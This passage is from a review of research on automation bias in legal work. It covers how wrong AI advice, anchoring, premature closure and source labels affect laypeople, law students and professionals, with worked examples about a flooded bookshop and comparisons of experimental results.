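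No group of students received the same recommendations from a human colleague, so the small amount of over-reliance in this experiment may not be specific to machines.

### Laypeople who judged guilt

Agudo and colleagues deliberately included wrong advice in their experiments, but the participants were members of the public and the task needed no legal knowledge. In the first experiment, 150 people in Spain each read three criminal cases: a homicide, a threat and a trespass. Each case had seven witness statements that pointed the same way, though two did so less clearly. The reference solution came from other people's earlier ratings of how strongly the statements suggested guilt or innocence.

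A fictitious AI system then gave a high or low probability of guilt, without reasons. It was right in the first two cases and wrong in the third. Half of the participants saw this assessment first, chose whether to confirm or modify it, and then gave their own judgment. The other half gave their judgment before seeing the assessment. None of the participants learned how accurate the system was.

As the previous section described, people who saw the wrong assessment before judging were much less accurate than those who judged first, although every witness statement contradicted the assessment. The advice influenced people about as strongly when it was right. Of those who saw it first, 63.2% judged both of the other cases, where the advice was right, correctly, compared with 35.1% of those who judged unaided. Participants seem to have moved towards the system's assessment in each case, with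 little ability to tell when it was wrong. Anchoring would produce the same pattern, and the experiment had no human adviser for comparison.

Agudo and colleagues then ran a larger experiment with easier cases. They recruited 260 Spanish speakers from several countries and gave each of them nine cases, three with a wrong assessment. They removed the ambiguous witness statements so that anyone who followed a wrong assessment would be contradicting obvious evidence. Participants gave their own judgments on a scale from 0 to 100 instead of the earlier three-point scale.

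Wrong advice had a smaller effect. When the witnesses pointed to innocence, people who had not seen the advice put the probability of guilt at 18.1 on average, compared with 28.2 for those who had. When the witnesses pointed to guilt, the averages were 79.8 without the advice and 70.8 with it. The advice moved judgments nine or ten points towards the wrong answer, but the average judgment still favoured the right one. A shift of that size would rarely turn a clear acquittal into a conviction, though it could matter in a close case.

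Correct advice no longer made a significant difference in the second experiment. Agudo and colleagues take this as a sign that correct support is less useful than it seems, while wrong support does real damage. A simpler explanation is that people hardly needed help with cases this clear. When people already answer well unaided, advice can do more harm than good. This matters when a law firm considers AI for routine questions that its lawyers already answer well.

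Making people commit to their own view before they see the machine's, a popular safeguard, had little lasting effect in either experiment. In the second, 21.1% of those who judged first endorsed at least one of the three wrong assessments, compared with 24.2% of those who saw the advice first. With the wrong assessment in front of them, 31.3% of those who judged first and 29.5% of the others were accurate in all three cases. Both differences are small enough to be due to chance.

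Earlier research gave more encouraging results. Agudo and colleagues cite an experiment by Green and Chen in which people predicted whether defendants would miss a court date or be arrested before trial. Those who made predictions both before and after seeing an algorithm's assessment were the most accurate. Agudo and colleagues also cite a study by Buçinca and colleagues, who asked people to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in a meal. When the AI's suggestion was wrong, people who answered before seeing it did better than those who saw it first.

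The layout of the final step may explain part of the conflict. Agudo's participants saw the machine's assessment with one button to confirm it and another to modify it, so even those who had just given a different answer started from the machine's answer rather than their own. A lawyer who writes down a view of the oven case and then edits the AI system's memo is in much the same position. It might work better to keep one's own answer on the page and treat the AI system as a second opinion. Agudo and colleagues recommend this, with a third person to settle disagreements, but they did not test it.

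Laypeople can also stop noticing that they don't know an answer. In *AI advice suppresses people’s willingness to say “I don’t know”*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) report five experiments with 3,132 participants. The researchers chose difficult questions on which the AI advice was wrong, and participants could always decline to answer. Constantin (2026), in *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident*, reports that "I don't know" answers fell from 44% without AI to 3% with it, and accuracy fell from 27% to 9%. Participants' confidence nearly doubled. The effect occurred whether people asked for the advice or it appeared on the screen unprompted.

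None of these questions came from legal practice, and the researchers chose them to defeat the AI system, so the drop in accuracy doesn't measure how useful the system usually is. The loss of "I don't know" answers is more relevant. A lawyer who is unsure whether an acceptance with extra terms makes a contract should say so and look it up, but a finished memo removes the occasion to do that. The law students' confidence did not rise comparably. Those with the assistant rated theirs 2.2 points higher on a 100-point scale, a difference that could be due to chance.

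When Marcoccia and colleagues rewarded accuracy and penalised errors, participants asked for AI advice less, followed it less, and answered more accurately. They also more often declined to answer, though still far less often than people who had no AI. Lawyers face heavier penalties than any experimenter can impose, which is some reason to expect them to do better than the public, but not to expect them to be immune to automation bias.

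### Does expertise protect?

The earlier finding that laypeople and professionals behave alike with decision aids in criminal justice differs from research in medicine, where experience makes a difference. The results below come from different tasks and measures, so their percentages are not directly comparable.

| Participants | Task | Result when the advice was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Laypeople (Agudo and colleagues, first experiment) | Judging guilt from witness statements | 36.8% accurate, against 66.2% before seeing the advice |
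| General participants (Marcoccia and colleagues) | Difficult questions | 9% accurate, against 27% without AI |
| Law students (Worledge and colleagues) | Checking default judgment requests | Caught most errors, but did slightly worse than unaided students on the same points |
| British general practitioners | Prescribing | Replaced a right answer with a wrong one in 5.2% of all cases |
| Inexperienced radiologists | Rating mammograms | 19.8% correct, against 79.7% with right advice |
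| Very experienced radiologists | Rating mammograms | 45.5% correct, against 82.3% with right advice |
| Practising lawyers and judges | Solving a legal case | No measurement |

The low figure for general practitioners exaggerates how much more resistant they were than the laypeople, because it counts all cases, including the 70% in which the advice was right. If every harmful switch followed wrong advice, general practitioners made such a switch in about one in six of the cases where the advice was wrong, which is still well below the radiologists' losses. However, the general practitioners had first decided alone, while the radiologists saw the suggestion along with the image and had just watched the system give ten right answers in a row. Such differences in procedure can easily outweigh differences between professions.

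The comparison between radiologists is more informative because all of them did the same task. Wrong suggestions lowered accuracy by about 60 percentage points among the inexperienced radiologists and about 37 among the very experienced ones, so expertise reduced the effect but did not eliminate it. The two groups were almost equally accurate when the suggestions were right, so a check of their ordinary work with the system would hardly have shown which radiologists it could mislead.

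Time pressure may reduce that protection. Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making Under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*, tested its effect on the pathology experts described in the first section. Time pressure did not make wrong advice overturn correct estimates more often, but it made the resulting errors more severe. A court attorney with four minutes per file has less time to check the advice than the law students, who had ten, and so may not perform as well as they did.

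Experts do much worse on questions that have no single right answer. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested 50 specialists in causal inference, the branch of statistics that studies what causes what. Each specialist analysed a dataset with an AI agent and then recommended whether to continue or end a policy. The analysis included four decisions, each with two defensible options. A coin flip determined which option the agent would favour, and the agent then made the best honest case for it. The specialists did not know that the agent's preference was random.

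Specialists chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if it had no influence. Those who had already taken a side were also much more likely to switch when the agent favoured the other side. The agent's preference on the final recommendation had a smaller direct effect of 17 percentage points, which could be due to chance. But 82% of the final recommendations could be predicted from the agent's preferences on the earlier steps, compared with 61% by always guessing the more common recommendation.

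More than half of the specialists rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When justifying their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer.

No option in this experiment was wrong, so following the agent was not strictly over-reliance, and a specialist who is indifferent between two sound methods loses nothing by taking the one offered. The result is still a concern for law. A sales lawyer has a reason to reject the AI memo in the oven case because she knows which statute applies, but her training gives her no such reason to reject a respectable argument for one reading of an ambiguous clause. Expertise should therefore protect lawyers most against plain errors of law in their own field, and least on the contested questions for which clients pay the most. This prediction is extrapolated from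 an experiment on data analysts, and nobody seems to have tested it on lawyers.

Legal training also doesn't make someone an expert in every area of law. A family lawyer who receives a memo on commercial sales may remember offer and acceptance from university but not the exceptions, and that partial knowledge can make a wrong answer convincing. The law students in Los Angeles had little experience, but they had received 80 minutes of instruction in the exact rules they were about to apply and could open the relevant page with one click. Their success may owe more to this preparation than to their legal education. Testing that would require a comparison with people from outside law who had received the same instruction.

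On the present evidence, legal expertise probably offers partial protection, mainly where the lawyer knows the specific rule and has time to check it. How much it offers is unknown. To measure it, experimenters would have to give the same wrong solution to specialists, lawyers from other fields and laypeople.

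## Neglecting other possible solutions

A lawyer can adopt a sound AI solution and still fail the client by missing a better claim, a defence or a contrary line of authority. This is a kind of omission error in which the lawyer misses a whole alternative solution. Accuracy scores don't measure it, because the adopted solution is correct.

Suppose a bookseller takes a ten-year lease on a shop after the landlord's agent assures her that the basement is "bone dry". Four months later, rainwater comes through a cracked basement wall and ruins $40,000 worth of books. The basement had also flooded the previous winter, and a contractor had patched the wall. The bookseller's lawyer gives the file to an AI system, which produces a memo with only one solution. The memo says that the lease obliges the landlord to keep the walls in repair, so the bookseller can claim the value of the books and insist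 on a proper repair.

Two other solutions are defensible. Because the agent's assurance was false, the bookseller may be able to rescind the lease, which means undoing it, handing back the shop and recovering rent. She may also have a negligence claim against the contractor, which would matter if the landlord had no money. Both have weaknesses. The landlord may reply that nobody had reported the new leak, and the lease may contain a clause saying that the tenant did not rely on anything the agent said. As for the negligence claim, the contractor may have done the work with reasonable care.

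The best choice depends largely on whether the bookseller wants to stay in a shop that floods, but the memo gives her lawyer no reason to ask. Everything in the memo is right, but if she pursues the repair claim and keeps paying rent, a court may later hold that she chose to keep the lease and can no longer rescind it.

The data analysts in the previous section mostly adopted whichever defensible option a coin flip had assigned to their AI agent. The experiment shows how strongly one proposal can steer experts, but it doesn't establish why. A lawyer who receives an AI proposal may anchor on it, stop searching once it looks adequate, or read the facts to fit it.

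### Anchoring

Most research on anchoring concerns numbers. *Anchoring Effect in Legal Decision-Making*, by Bystranowski, Janik and colleagues, combined 29 studies of numeric legal decisions such as damages and prison terms, with 8,549 participants. In studies with a control group, anchors shifted decisions by an average of 0.58 standard deviations, a medium-sized effect. Some of that may reflect publication bias, the tendency of journals to publish positive results. But *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a meta-analysis of research well beyond law, found the general effect remained large after correcting for this bias. The effect was smaller or absent when the number was incidental, unlike an AI system's proposed solution.

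The bookseller's lawyer, however, is choosing between claims rather than numbers. Whether this evidence applies to her case depends on how anchoring works, which psychologists disagree about. According to the selective accessibility model, people first consider whether the anchor could be right, which brings supporting knowledge to mind and influences where they look next. According to scale distortion theory, an anchor changes only how people use the response scale. For example, a ten-year sentence may seem short to a judge after someone mentions twenty, even though the judge's view of the crime hasn't changed.

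Of the two theories of anchoring, only selective accessibility predicts that a memo about repairs would make a lawyer less likely to think of rescission. According to this theory, a lawyer who starts by asking whether this is a repair case will recall repair cases. Bystranowski and colleagues conclude that the evidence favours neither theory, so anchoring is a plausible but unproven explanation for neglected claims.

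A study of legal search tools comes closer to the lawyer's situation. In *Investigating the Influence of Legal Case Retrieval Systems on Users' Decision Process*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) recruited 94 criminal law students in China, most of whom had passed the national judicial exam, and analysed the answers of 89. The students read the facts of four real cases and chose a prison sentence for each. They also saw six relevant earlier cases, presented as the results of a legal search. The researchers varied the severity of the sentences in these earlier cases. A balanced list had two light, two middling and two harsh sentences, a light list had three light and three middling, and a harsh list had three middling and three harsh.

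| Crime | Average sentence after light list (months) | After balanced list | After harsh list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injury | 6.7 | 5.7 | 7.3 |
| Robbery | 32.9 | 37.1 | 49.6 |
| Rape | 30.5 | 34.0 | 38.7 |
| Murder | 136.5 | 135.1 | 161.5 |

The harsh list led to significantly longer sentences than the balanced list for robbery (by about a year), rape and murder. The light list made no significant difference. Wang and colleagues ran twelve comparisons, so a borderline result such as the one for rape (p = 0.042) could be chance, but the harsh list produced the longest average sentence for every crime.

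The system did not recommend a sentence and every case on the lists was real, so the selection of precedents was enough to change the outcome. A legal AI system makes a similar selection when it cites three cases out of thirty. The students may have been reasoning sensibly, because courts use earlier cases to keep sentences consistent, and three harsh precedents are some evidence that courts punish the crime severely. But the students could not tell from the list that lighter cases had been left out.

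The injury case also produced a result that simple anchoring does not predict. Six of the 32 students with the harsh list chose supervision or detention, the mildest penalties available, as did four of the 30 with the balanced list and none of the 27 with the light list. In interviews, some of them explained that the defendant's conduct seemed mild compared with the conduct in the retrieved cases.

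Showing people a second proposal may offset the first across a group without doing so for each person. In *Combined Anchoring*, Imhoff and Nickolaus (2021) gave 475 German law students a manslaughter file that included sentencing demands from both the prosecution and the defence. Both demands influenced the sentences, and their order made no difference. The best fit to the results was that the prosecution's demand influenced some students and the defence's influenced others. If lawyers react to legal arguments in the same way, a firm whose AI system always proposes two solutions could give balanced advice overall even though each lawyer had seriously considered only one.

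### Stopping at the first adequate answer

The repair claim is good enough to advise on, so the lawyer may stop there. In medicine, this is called premature closure. In *Premature closure underlies bias in medical diagnosis in students*, Al Essa and colleagues gave medical students cases with a distracting feature that fitted a wrong diagnosis as well as the right one. The feature appeared early, late or not at all. Students who saw it early spent less time on the case, which suggests that they settled on an answer and stopped, since weighing two diagnoses against each other should have taken longer.

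Lack of knowledge may be part of the reason. Norman (2026) reports in *The stories the data can tell* that the students were right only 27% of the time even without the distracting feature. Al Essa and colleagues also say that missing knowledge can leave people vulnerable to bias. A lawyer who doesn't know that a false assurance can undo a lease will stop at the repair claim because nothing else comes to mind.

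AI advice can also change how much evidence people want before they accept an answer. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, asked 290 laypeople whether a given theme was present in sets of 16 words. Some worked alone. Others received a recommendation from an AI system that was right 70% of the time, with or without an explanation, or could explore the evidence without any recommendation. The researchers then calculated each person's threshold for accepting a theme:

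c = −½ [Z(H) + Z(F)]

Here H is the share of real themes the person accepted, F is the share of absent themes the person accepted, and Z converts each share into a position on the normal curve. A lower c means the person accepts a theme on less evidence. For example, someone who accepts 50% of real themes and 7% of absent ones has a c of about 0.74. If those shares rise to 60% and 10%, c falls to about 0.51, although the person's ability to tell real themes from absent ones has hardly changed.

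A recommendation without an explanation lowered c by 0.19 compared with working alone, and a recommendation with an explanation lowered it by 0.34. Exploring the evidence without a recommendation made no significant difference. Overall accuracy was similar in all groups, so measuring only accuracy would not have revealed the change. The larger effect of explanations is a concern for law because a legal memo is mostly explanation.

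The lower threshold was not clearly worse, because people who worked alone were very reluctant to accept a theme, and a small push towards acceptance could correct excessive caution. The task also measured how readily people accept one answer, not whether they go on to look for others. A lawyer might accept the repair claim quickly and still ask what else the client could do.

### Reading the facts to fit the proposal

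People who lean towards one answer often start to see the evidence as supporting it. Psychologists call this coherence-based reasoning. The agent's phrase "bone dry" could be a statement of fact or mere sales talk. A lawyer who already thinks of the bookseller's problem as a repair case may read it as sales talk, which makes rescission look weak.

Legal views can shift quickly once someone has a position to defend, as an experiment without AI found. Spamann (2020), in *Lawyers' Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention*, studied 391 students at two leading American law schools who held mock Supreme Court arguments in an insider trading case. The students were randomly assigned to be counsel for the government, counsel for the defendant, or judge. Afterwards, they predicted who would win. Half of the government's advocates predicted a government win, compared with 20%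 of the defendant's advocates and 40% of the judges. Most students had received their roles within the previous 40 minutes.

In two semesters, Spamann also had a random half of the students read a reminder that they had been advocates and should now answer as "a neutral, sober observer". The gap between the two sides was 26 percentage points among students who saw the reminder and 31 points among those who had also received their roles in class but saw no reminder. That difference could easily be due to chance, but the reminded group was too small to rule out a sizeable benefit. Spamann notes that other researchers had eliminated a similar bias by asking people to write down the weaknesses of their own case, though those participants were not lawyers and the questions were not legal.

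This experiment is only indirect evidence about AI advice. The students were told to argue for one side. A lawyer reading a memo has no such instruction, although one who turns the memo into a letter or a court filing does start to argue for its conclusion. Role-induced bias also favours the client's side in general, and all three of the bookseller's claims support her side, so this bias doesn't explain why her lawyer would miss rescission. It could explain why the lawyer overlooks the landlord's defence that nobody had reported the leak. Because of this bias, a lawyer is also already inclined to agree with a memo that favours the client.

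### Telling the mechanisms apart

All three mechanisms could lead the lawyer to recommend the repair claim and nothing else, so the final advice doesn't reveal which one was at work. To find out, experimenters could give lawyers the bookseller's file with or without the repair memo and record how long they work. They could then ask for any other claims and, after that, show everyone the rescission claim and ask how strong it is. The mechanisms predict different results:

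| Mechanism | Time compared with unaided lawyers | Other claims the lawyer names when asked | Rating of the rescission claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | Similar | Mostly claims close to the memo's, such as a rent reduction | Similar to that of unaided lawyers |
| Stopping early | Shorter | Rescission, if the lawyer knows the rule | Similar to that of unaided lawyers |
| Reading the facts to fit | Similar | Possibly rescission | Lower, because the lawyer takes "bone dry" as sales talk |

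The mechanisms can also combine, since a lawyer who starts from the repair claim may also stop early. But knowing the main cause would help in choosing a way to correct the problem. Asking "What else could the client do?" should help a lawyer who stopped too soon, but it would help less if the lawyer has already read the facts in a way that makes the alternatives look weak.

### One recommendation or several

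If a single recommendation narrows a lawyer's attention, a system that presents several possibilities might widen it. Tim Miller proposed this approach in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023). The system gives evidence for and against each hypothesis the user chooses to examine, rather than recommending an answer. Experiments with such systems have had mixed results, and the ones described here did not involve legal work.

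*Can Less Be More?*, by de Vries, Franke and Schrills, reports a medical experiment comparing two simulated systems for forearm fractures in children. One recommended a single diagnosis and treatment and gave reasons, while the other let users test and compare several hypotheses. Eleven doctors and ten medical students used both, and the researchers planted wrong advice in three of the twelve cases. The doctors and students did not differ significantly on any measure in how they responded to the two designs. When the advice was wrong, the students seemed to do worse with the system that let them compare hypotheses, while the doctors did not. With so few participants, this may be chance. If it is real, comparing hypotheses may help only people who know enough to judge between them.

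Two larger experiments with laypeople produced conflicting results. In *From Evidence to Decision* (2024), Le and colleagues asked people to classify house prices as low, medium or high. Participants who saw evidence for the different possibilities made better decisions and over-relied less than those who received a recommendation, and they took about as long. In *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (2024), Kornowicz asked people to estimate how likely each of four individuals was to earn more than the median income. Participants who could call up evidence for and against, but received no recommendation, did not make significantly better estimates and engaged with the evidence only superficially.

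The two studies may conflict because Le's participants saw some evidence from the start, while Kornowicz's had to click a button to see it. The tasks and payments also differed, so this is only a guess. But a list of three claims won't help the bookseller if her lawyer reads only the first.

These tasks also had a fixed set of answers, such as three price bands. In law, the system first has to find the possible solutions. If it lists the repair claim, the negligence claim and a rent reduction, the lawyer may take the list as complete and be even less likely to think of rescission.

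### Would lawyers have missed them anyway?

Long before lawyers had AI, they settled on answers too early. *The first step is admitting we have a problem* (2018), an article in the Canadian online legal magazine Slaw, describes research suggesting that legal researchers tend to look for what they expect and stop when they find it. It also cites a survey of 100 American judges which found that lawyers frequently missed relevant authority.

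*An Evaluation of Retrieval Effectiveness for a Full-Text Document-Retrieval System* (Blair and Maron, 1985) measured how much lawyers can overestimate the completeness of their searches. Two lawyers defending a large corporate lawsuit worked with paralegals to search nearly 40,000 documents by keyword. For each request, they continued until they believed they had found more than 75% of the relevant documents. On average, they had found about 20%. About 79% of the documents they retrieved were relevant, so the results looked good and the lawyers had little sign of how much was missing. The software is long outdated, but a well-argued AI memo could give the same false impression of completeness.

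Research tools also affect which claims people think of. Krieger and Kuh (2014), in *Accessing Law*, gave 20 law students a landlord and tenant problem that raised possible issues in property, contract and tort law. Ten students used printed books and ten used electronic databases. Nine of the students with books searched for property concepts, and none built a search around contract or tort. Of the students with databases, four searched for property concepts, three for contract concepts and three for tort concepts. Krieger and Kuh describe the study as small and preliminary, but it suggests that narrow searches are common without AI and that books and databases may narrow them in different ways.

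When a lawyer reads an AI memo and misses a claim, the memo is therefore not always the cause. As with the deposit in the oven case, only a comparison with unaided lawyers would show how many misses the memo caused, and nobody appears to have done this with practising lawyers.

AI could still make missed claims harder to catch. Unaided lawyers may start from different ideas, so a colleague who reviews the bookseller's file may think of rescission even if the bookseller's lawyer did not. If both have read the same AI memo, they are more likely to miss the same claim. If this conjecture is right, counting how many claims each lawyer considers could understate the harm to a firm.

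AI can also add possibilities. In *Towards accurate differential diagnosis with large language models*, clinicians listed possible diagnoses on their own and then used AMIE, an AI system that suggested a broad range of others. They tended to anchor on their first lists, but also filtered the system's suggestions and ended up with more comprehensive lists. The bookseller's lawyer might similarly benefit from asking the AI system for all of the bookseller's options, instead of asking only whether she can recover the value of the books.

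## Machine advice against the same advice from a person

A lawyer who anchors on an AI memo, or stops work once it looks adequate, might do the same with a colleague's memo. Many warnings about automation bias also assume that people give the same advice more weight when they believe a machine wrote it.

Evidence offered for this claim often concerns a different question. Suppose a partner in a law firm has two memos on the bookseller's flooded shop, one from an AI system and one from an associate. She could judge which is better with the names removed or with the names attached. Or she could advise the bookseller, and a colleague could check whose memo her advice follows. The three results may differ. The partner may prefer the AI memo while she doesn't know who wrote it, because it is clearer, then mark it down when she finds out, and still follow it because she can find nothing wrong with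 it.

If a partner prefers an AI's memo without knowing which memo the AI wrote, the preference is for the text rather than for machines. Such blind comparisons indicate how much of people's reliance on AI could be a response to the text.

### Preferences when the source is hidden

Law professors preferred AI answers to their colleagues' answers in a blind comparison on contract law. In *Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers*, Salinas, Frieders and colleagues (2026) had sixteen professors at American law schools write 40 questions that a student might ask after class. The professors answered the questions themselves, then judged 2,918 pairs of answers, each containing one from a colleague and one from an AI system. They preferred the AI answer 75% of the time, and the AI systems did about as well as the best professors. The professors flagged 12% of their colleagues' answers as harmful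 to a student's learning, compared with 3.5% of the AI answers. According to Stanford's *AI outperforms law professors in blind study*, the researchers matched the AI answers to the human ones in length and structure, so answer length does not explain the preference.

These were short explanations for students, whereas a memo for a client also depends on the facts in the file. The professors' preference doesn't prove that the AI answers were correct. Sarath Sanga, one of the researchers, told Stanford that two opposing arguments in law can both be good. The study tested whether AI met the standard by which lawyers judge each other's arguments. But if AI answers to contract questions are better on average, it may be sensible for a lawyer to give them more weight than a colleague's, even though this will sometimes lead to a wrong answer.

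Laypeople also preferred AI advice when they did not know who had written it, though by a smaller margin. Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues (2025), in *Objection Overruled!*, asked people how confident they would feel acting on ChatGPT's and lawyers' short answers to eighteen legal questions. On a nine-point scale, the 50 people who did not know the source gave ChatGPT's answers an average of 7.23 and the lawyers' answers 6.74. Another 78 people who did not know the source gave them 7.08 and 6.82.

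Style may account for some of this. ChatGPT's answers were shorter than the lawyers' (124 words on average against 170) but scored as harder to read, and Schneiders and colleagues suggest that people may have mistaken complexity for quality. They also note that lawyers tend to hedge, while AI systems tend to sound confident. People asked how confident they would feel acting on an answer may well prefer one that sounds confident.

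Schneiders and colleagues did not check whether the advice was right. In one of their examples, a homeowner is building a metal fence, but the council has refused planning permission and insisted on plain timber. ChatGPT's advice was to comply, while the lawyer said that a fence within the height limits needs no planning permission, and that the rules restrict its colour or material only if the building is listed or stands somewhere like a conservation area. If the lawyer was right, a homeowner who found ChatGPT more convincing could give up a fence that the law allows.

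Schneiders and colleagues also asked 110 other people to judge whether a lawyer or ChatGPT had written each answer. These people were right 59% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Some people in the blind groups may therefore have suspected which answers came from ChatGPT, and that evidently did not deter them.

### Ratings when people know the source

The preference for ChatGPT disappeared when people knew who had written each answer. Another 50 people read the same answers with the source named and gave ChatGPT's an average of 7.42 and the lawyers' 7.30, a difference that could easily be chance. Compared with the blind group, they rated the lawyers' answers 0.56 points higher and ChatGPT's only 0.19 points higher. Naming the source therefore seems to have raised ratings of the lawyers' answers more than ratings of ChatGPT's, the opposite of what the claim about machine advice predicts.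 The evidence for this is weak (p = 0.04), and a Bayesian analysis by the same researchers gave it only slight support.

Harasta and colleagues found that people with legal training showed a clearer preference for documents labeled as human work. In early 2024, the researchers gave 33 lawyers and 42 law students in Czechia two one-page documents in which a tenant acknowledges a debt for unpaid rent. Both documents were legally valid and written by people. Every participant saw one marked as AI-generated and the other as human-crafted, and the researchers swapped the labels for about half of them. The scores below are averages on a five-point scale for lawyers and students together.

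| Document | Correctness, human label | Correctness, AI label | Language, human label | Language, AI label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longer (about 250 words) | 4.87 | 4.44 | 4.64 | 3.85 |
| Shorter (about 200 words) | 4.50 | 4.00 | 4.44 | 4.11 |

Participants generally preferred the longer document. But they rated the shorter one slightly higher for correctness when it carried the human label and the longer one carried the AI label.

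The label seemed to affect the students more than the lawyers, though this difference could be due to chance. The students' average score for correctness was 4.81 with the human label and 4.19 with the AI label, while the lawyers' averages were 4.55 and 4.24. Of the 33 lawyers, 14 gave the human-labelled document the higher score for correctness, five gave it to the AI-labelled one, and 14 scored them equally. A sign test gives a p-value of about 0.06, so it is not certain that lawyers, considered separately from the students, mark down an AI-labelled document for correctness. For language, 18 lawyers favoured the human label and four the AI label, a split that chance would rarely produce.

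Participants' written comments suggest that the label changed their view of the drafting more than their view of whether the document would work. Nobody criticised either document for missing a legal requirement or failing to have its intended effect, whichever label it carried. Complaints about the AI-labelled documents concerned wording, structure and missing detail. One participant thought a paragraph sounded "artificial" but acknowledged that it contained the same information as the human-written document.

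The design may have exaggerated the label's effect. Participants saw the two labels side by side, which made the source hard to ignore. They also always rated the AI-labelled document first, so a tendency to score the second document higher would look like a preference for human authors.

### Whose advice people act on

Some of the best evidence that people favour machine advice comes from a non-legal task. Sele and Chugunova (2024), in *Putting a human in the loop*, asked 292 people, just over half of them students at the technical university ETH Zurich, to predict how American school students had ranked in a maths test. Participants saw a short profile of each student and chose to receive an estimate from either a statistical model or another person. The experimenters told them that both were wrong by 15 to 20 percentiles on average. The two estimates for each student were almost identical,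 never differing by more than two percentiles.

Participants who had to submit the model's estimate unchanged chose the model 66% of the time, compared with 73% for those who could adjust the estimate. This suggests that people are more willing to take a machine's advice when they can edit it, as lawyers nearly always can with an AI memo.

The two advisers were equally good, so how people treated the estimates matters more than which adviser they chose. Sele and Chugunova sometimes gave participants the source they had not chosen, so that the same person's responses to both sources could be compared. People adjusted the model's estimates as often as the human ones. When they did, they moved about 10.5 percentiles away from the model's estimate and 0.9 percentiles further from a person's. The machine label therefore clearly affected which adviser people chose, but only slightly affected how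 closely they followed the advice.

The other person in this experiment was an anonymous online worker, not an expert. The participants were young (24 on average), and most studied science or engineering. They rated their attitude to algorithms at 67 out of 100, but only 50 when the algorithm would make important decisions about people, including legal ones, so even this group might not have preferred the model for a legal problem.

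A second experiment found a larger effect on what people did with the advice. Bogert, Lauharatanahirun and Schecter (2022), in *Human preferences toward algorithmic advice in a word association task*, gave 154 online workers puzzles in which one word links three others, such as "ball" for "base", "room" and "bowling". Participants answered, received advice, and could then change their answer. One group believed the advice came from an algorithm trained on similar puzzles, and the other believed it was the consensus of other people. Half of the advice was wrong but plausible. For "cross", "rain" and "tie", the correct answer was "bow", but the advice was "hair", which fits only two of the words.

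People changed their answers 31% of the time after advice from the supposed algorithm and 18% of the time after advice from the supposed crowd. They also became more confident with the algorithm, and those who received wrong advice from it were about as confident as those who received correct advice from the crowd. At the end, 66.5% of the algorithm group's answers were right, compared with 79.7% of the crowd group's. Bogert and colleagues concluded that people using algorithmic advice were less likely to find the correct answer.

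The published counts suggest, however, that the final gap in accuracy existed before either group received advice, probably because chance had put stronger puzzle solvers in the crowd group. The counts imply that the algorithm group started with about 59% of answers right and the crowd group with about 73%. Advice then raised accuracy by about eight percentage points in the algorithm group and seven in the crowd group.

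The same imbalance exaggerates the difference in how often people changed their answers, because people with a wrong answer have more reason to change it. People changed about 68% of wrong first answers after the algorithm's advice and about 60% after the crowd's. For right first answers, the figures were about 6% and 3%. Both differences are in the same direction as the headline figures but much smaller. When Bogert and colleagues controlled for whether the first answer was right, the algorithm label still nearly doubled the odds of a change. The study still supports a preference for machine advice, but it is poor evidence that this preference harmed accuracy.

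Participants also had no information about how accurate either source was, so some may reasonably have expected an algorithm trained on word puzzles to beat a crowd of strangers. Sele and Chugunova largely removed this reason to favor the algorithm by giving both sources the same stated accuracy, and they found a much weaker effect on how closely people followed the advice.

So far, laypeople have followed legal advice from machines and people about equally. Aydin and Malle (2024), in *Dissociated Responses to AI*, gave 196 people two cases that could reasonably go either way, one about parole and one about an insanity plea. Participants said how strongly they supported each outcome, read an argument for one side, and answered again. The groups differed only in whether the argument came from a "legal advisor" or an "AI legal advisor".

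Arguments moved people by five to nine points on a 100-point scale, and labeling the advisor as an AI or a human made no significant difference. But people approved less of the AI advisor. In the insanity case, they rated it 49.1 out of 100 and the human advisor 59.0 for the same argument. The parole case showed a difference in the same direction, but with less certainty. People's approval of an advisor was unrelated to how far the argument had moved them.

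Aydin and Malle then had 211 other people hear both advisors argue opposite sides of a single case. The two advisors were again about equally persuasive, even in direct competition. The gap in approval remained, and reached 23 points in the insanity case. People considered the AI advisor only slightly less competent and reliable than the human one (3.14 against 3.47), but much less ethical and sincere (2.54 against 3.48).

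Participants who disliked the AI advisor still moved towards its argument, so distrust may not protect people from wrong advice. Kennedy and colleagues found a similar gap between attitudes and behaviour among people with experience of policing or law. Asking lawyers whether they trust AI may therefore reveal little about how much it influences them.

In *Judges versus artificial intelligence in juror decision-making in criminal trials*, Watamura, Liu and Ioku (2025) report two experiments in Japan in which they asked members of the public to imagine themselves as jurors deciding a sentence. The defendant in the first experiment was a woman who had killed her husband, and the defendant in the second was a man who had killed his mother. For half of the participants, the judge recommended prison and the AI system a suspended sentence. For the other half, the recommendations were reversed. Participants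 then chose a point on a scale from 1 (suspended sentence) to 8 (prison).

People did not defer mainly to the judge or mainly to the AI system in either experiment. If they had, they would have been harsher when the one they deferred to recommended prison. They also did not turn to the judge when there were mitigating circumstances, such as years of domestic violence, although Watamura and colleagues had expected human understanding to count for more there. The circumstances themselves made a large difference. In the first experiment, the average answer was 3.43 with them and 5.20 without.

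Watamura and colleagues interpret this as equal deference to the judge and the AI system. It could just as well mean that people ignored both, since two opposite recommendations would cancel out whether they had equal weight or none. A group that received only one recommendation, or none, would have helped to distinguish these explanations. They also excluded about half of the participants for failing questions about the story, leaving 787 in the first experiment and 860 in the second. The remaining participants had read the case closely and may have been more inclined than most people to form their own view.

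People can also rate an AI adviser far above a human one without acting differently as a result. Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, entered people in a lottery for £97 and asked how much of the prize they would give to a malaria charity if they won. Some first discussed the decision in a live chat with ChatGPT, some did so with another participant, and the rest had no discussion. Those who had talked to ChatGPT rated their adviser as much more rational, trustworthy and convincing than those who had talked to a person, with differences of about 0.9 standard deviations.

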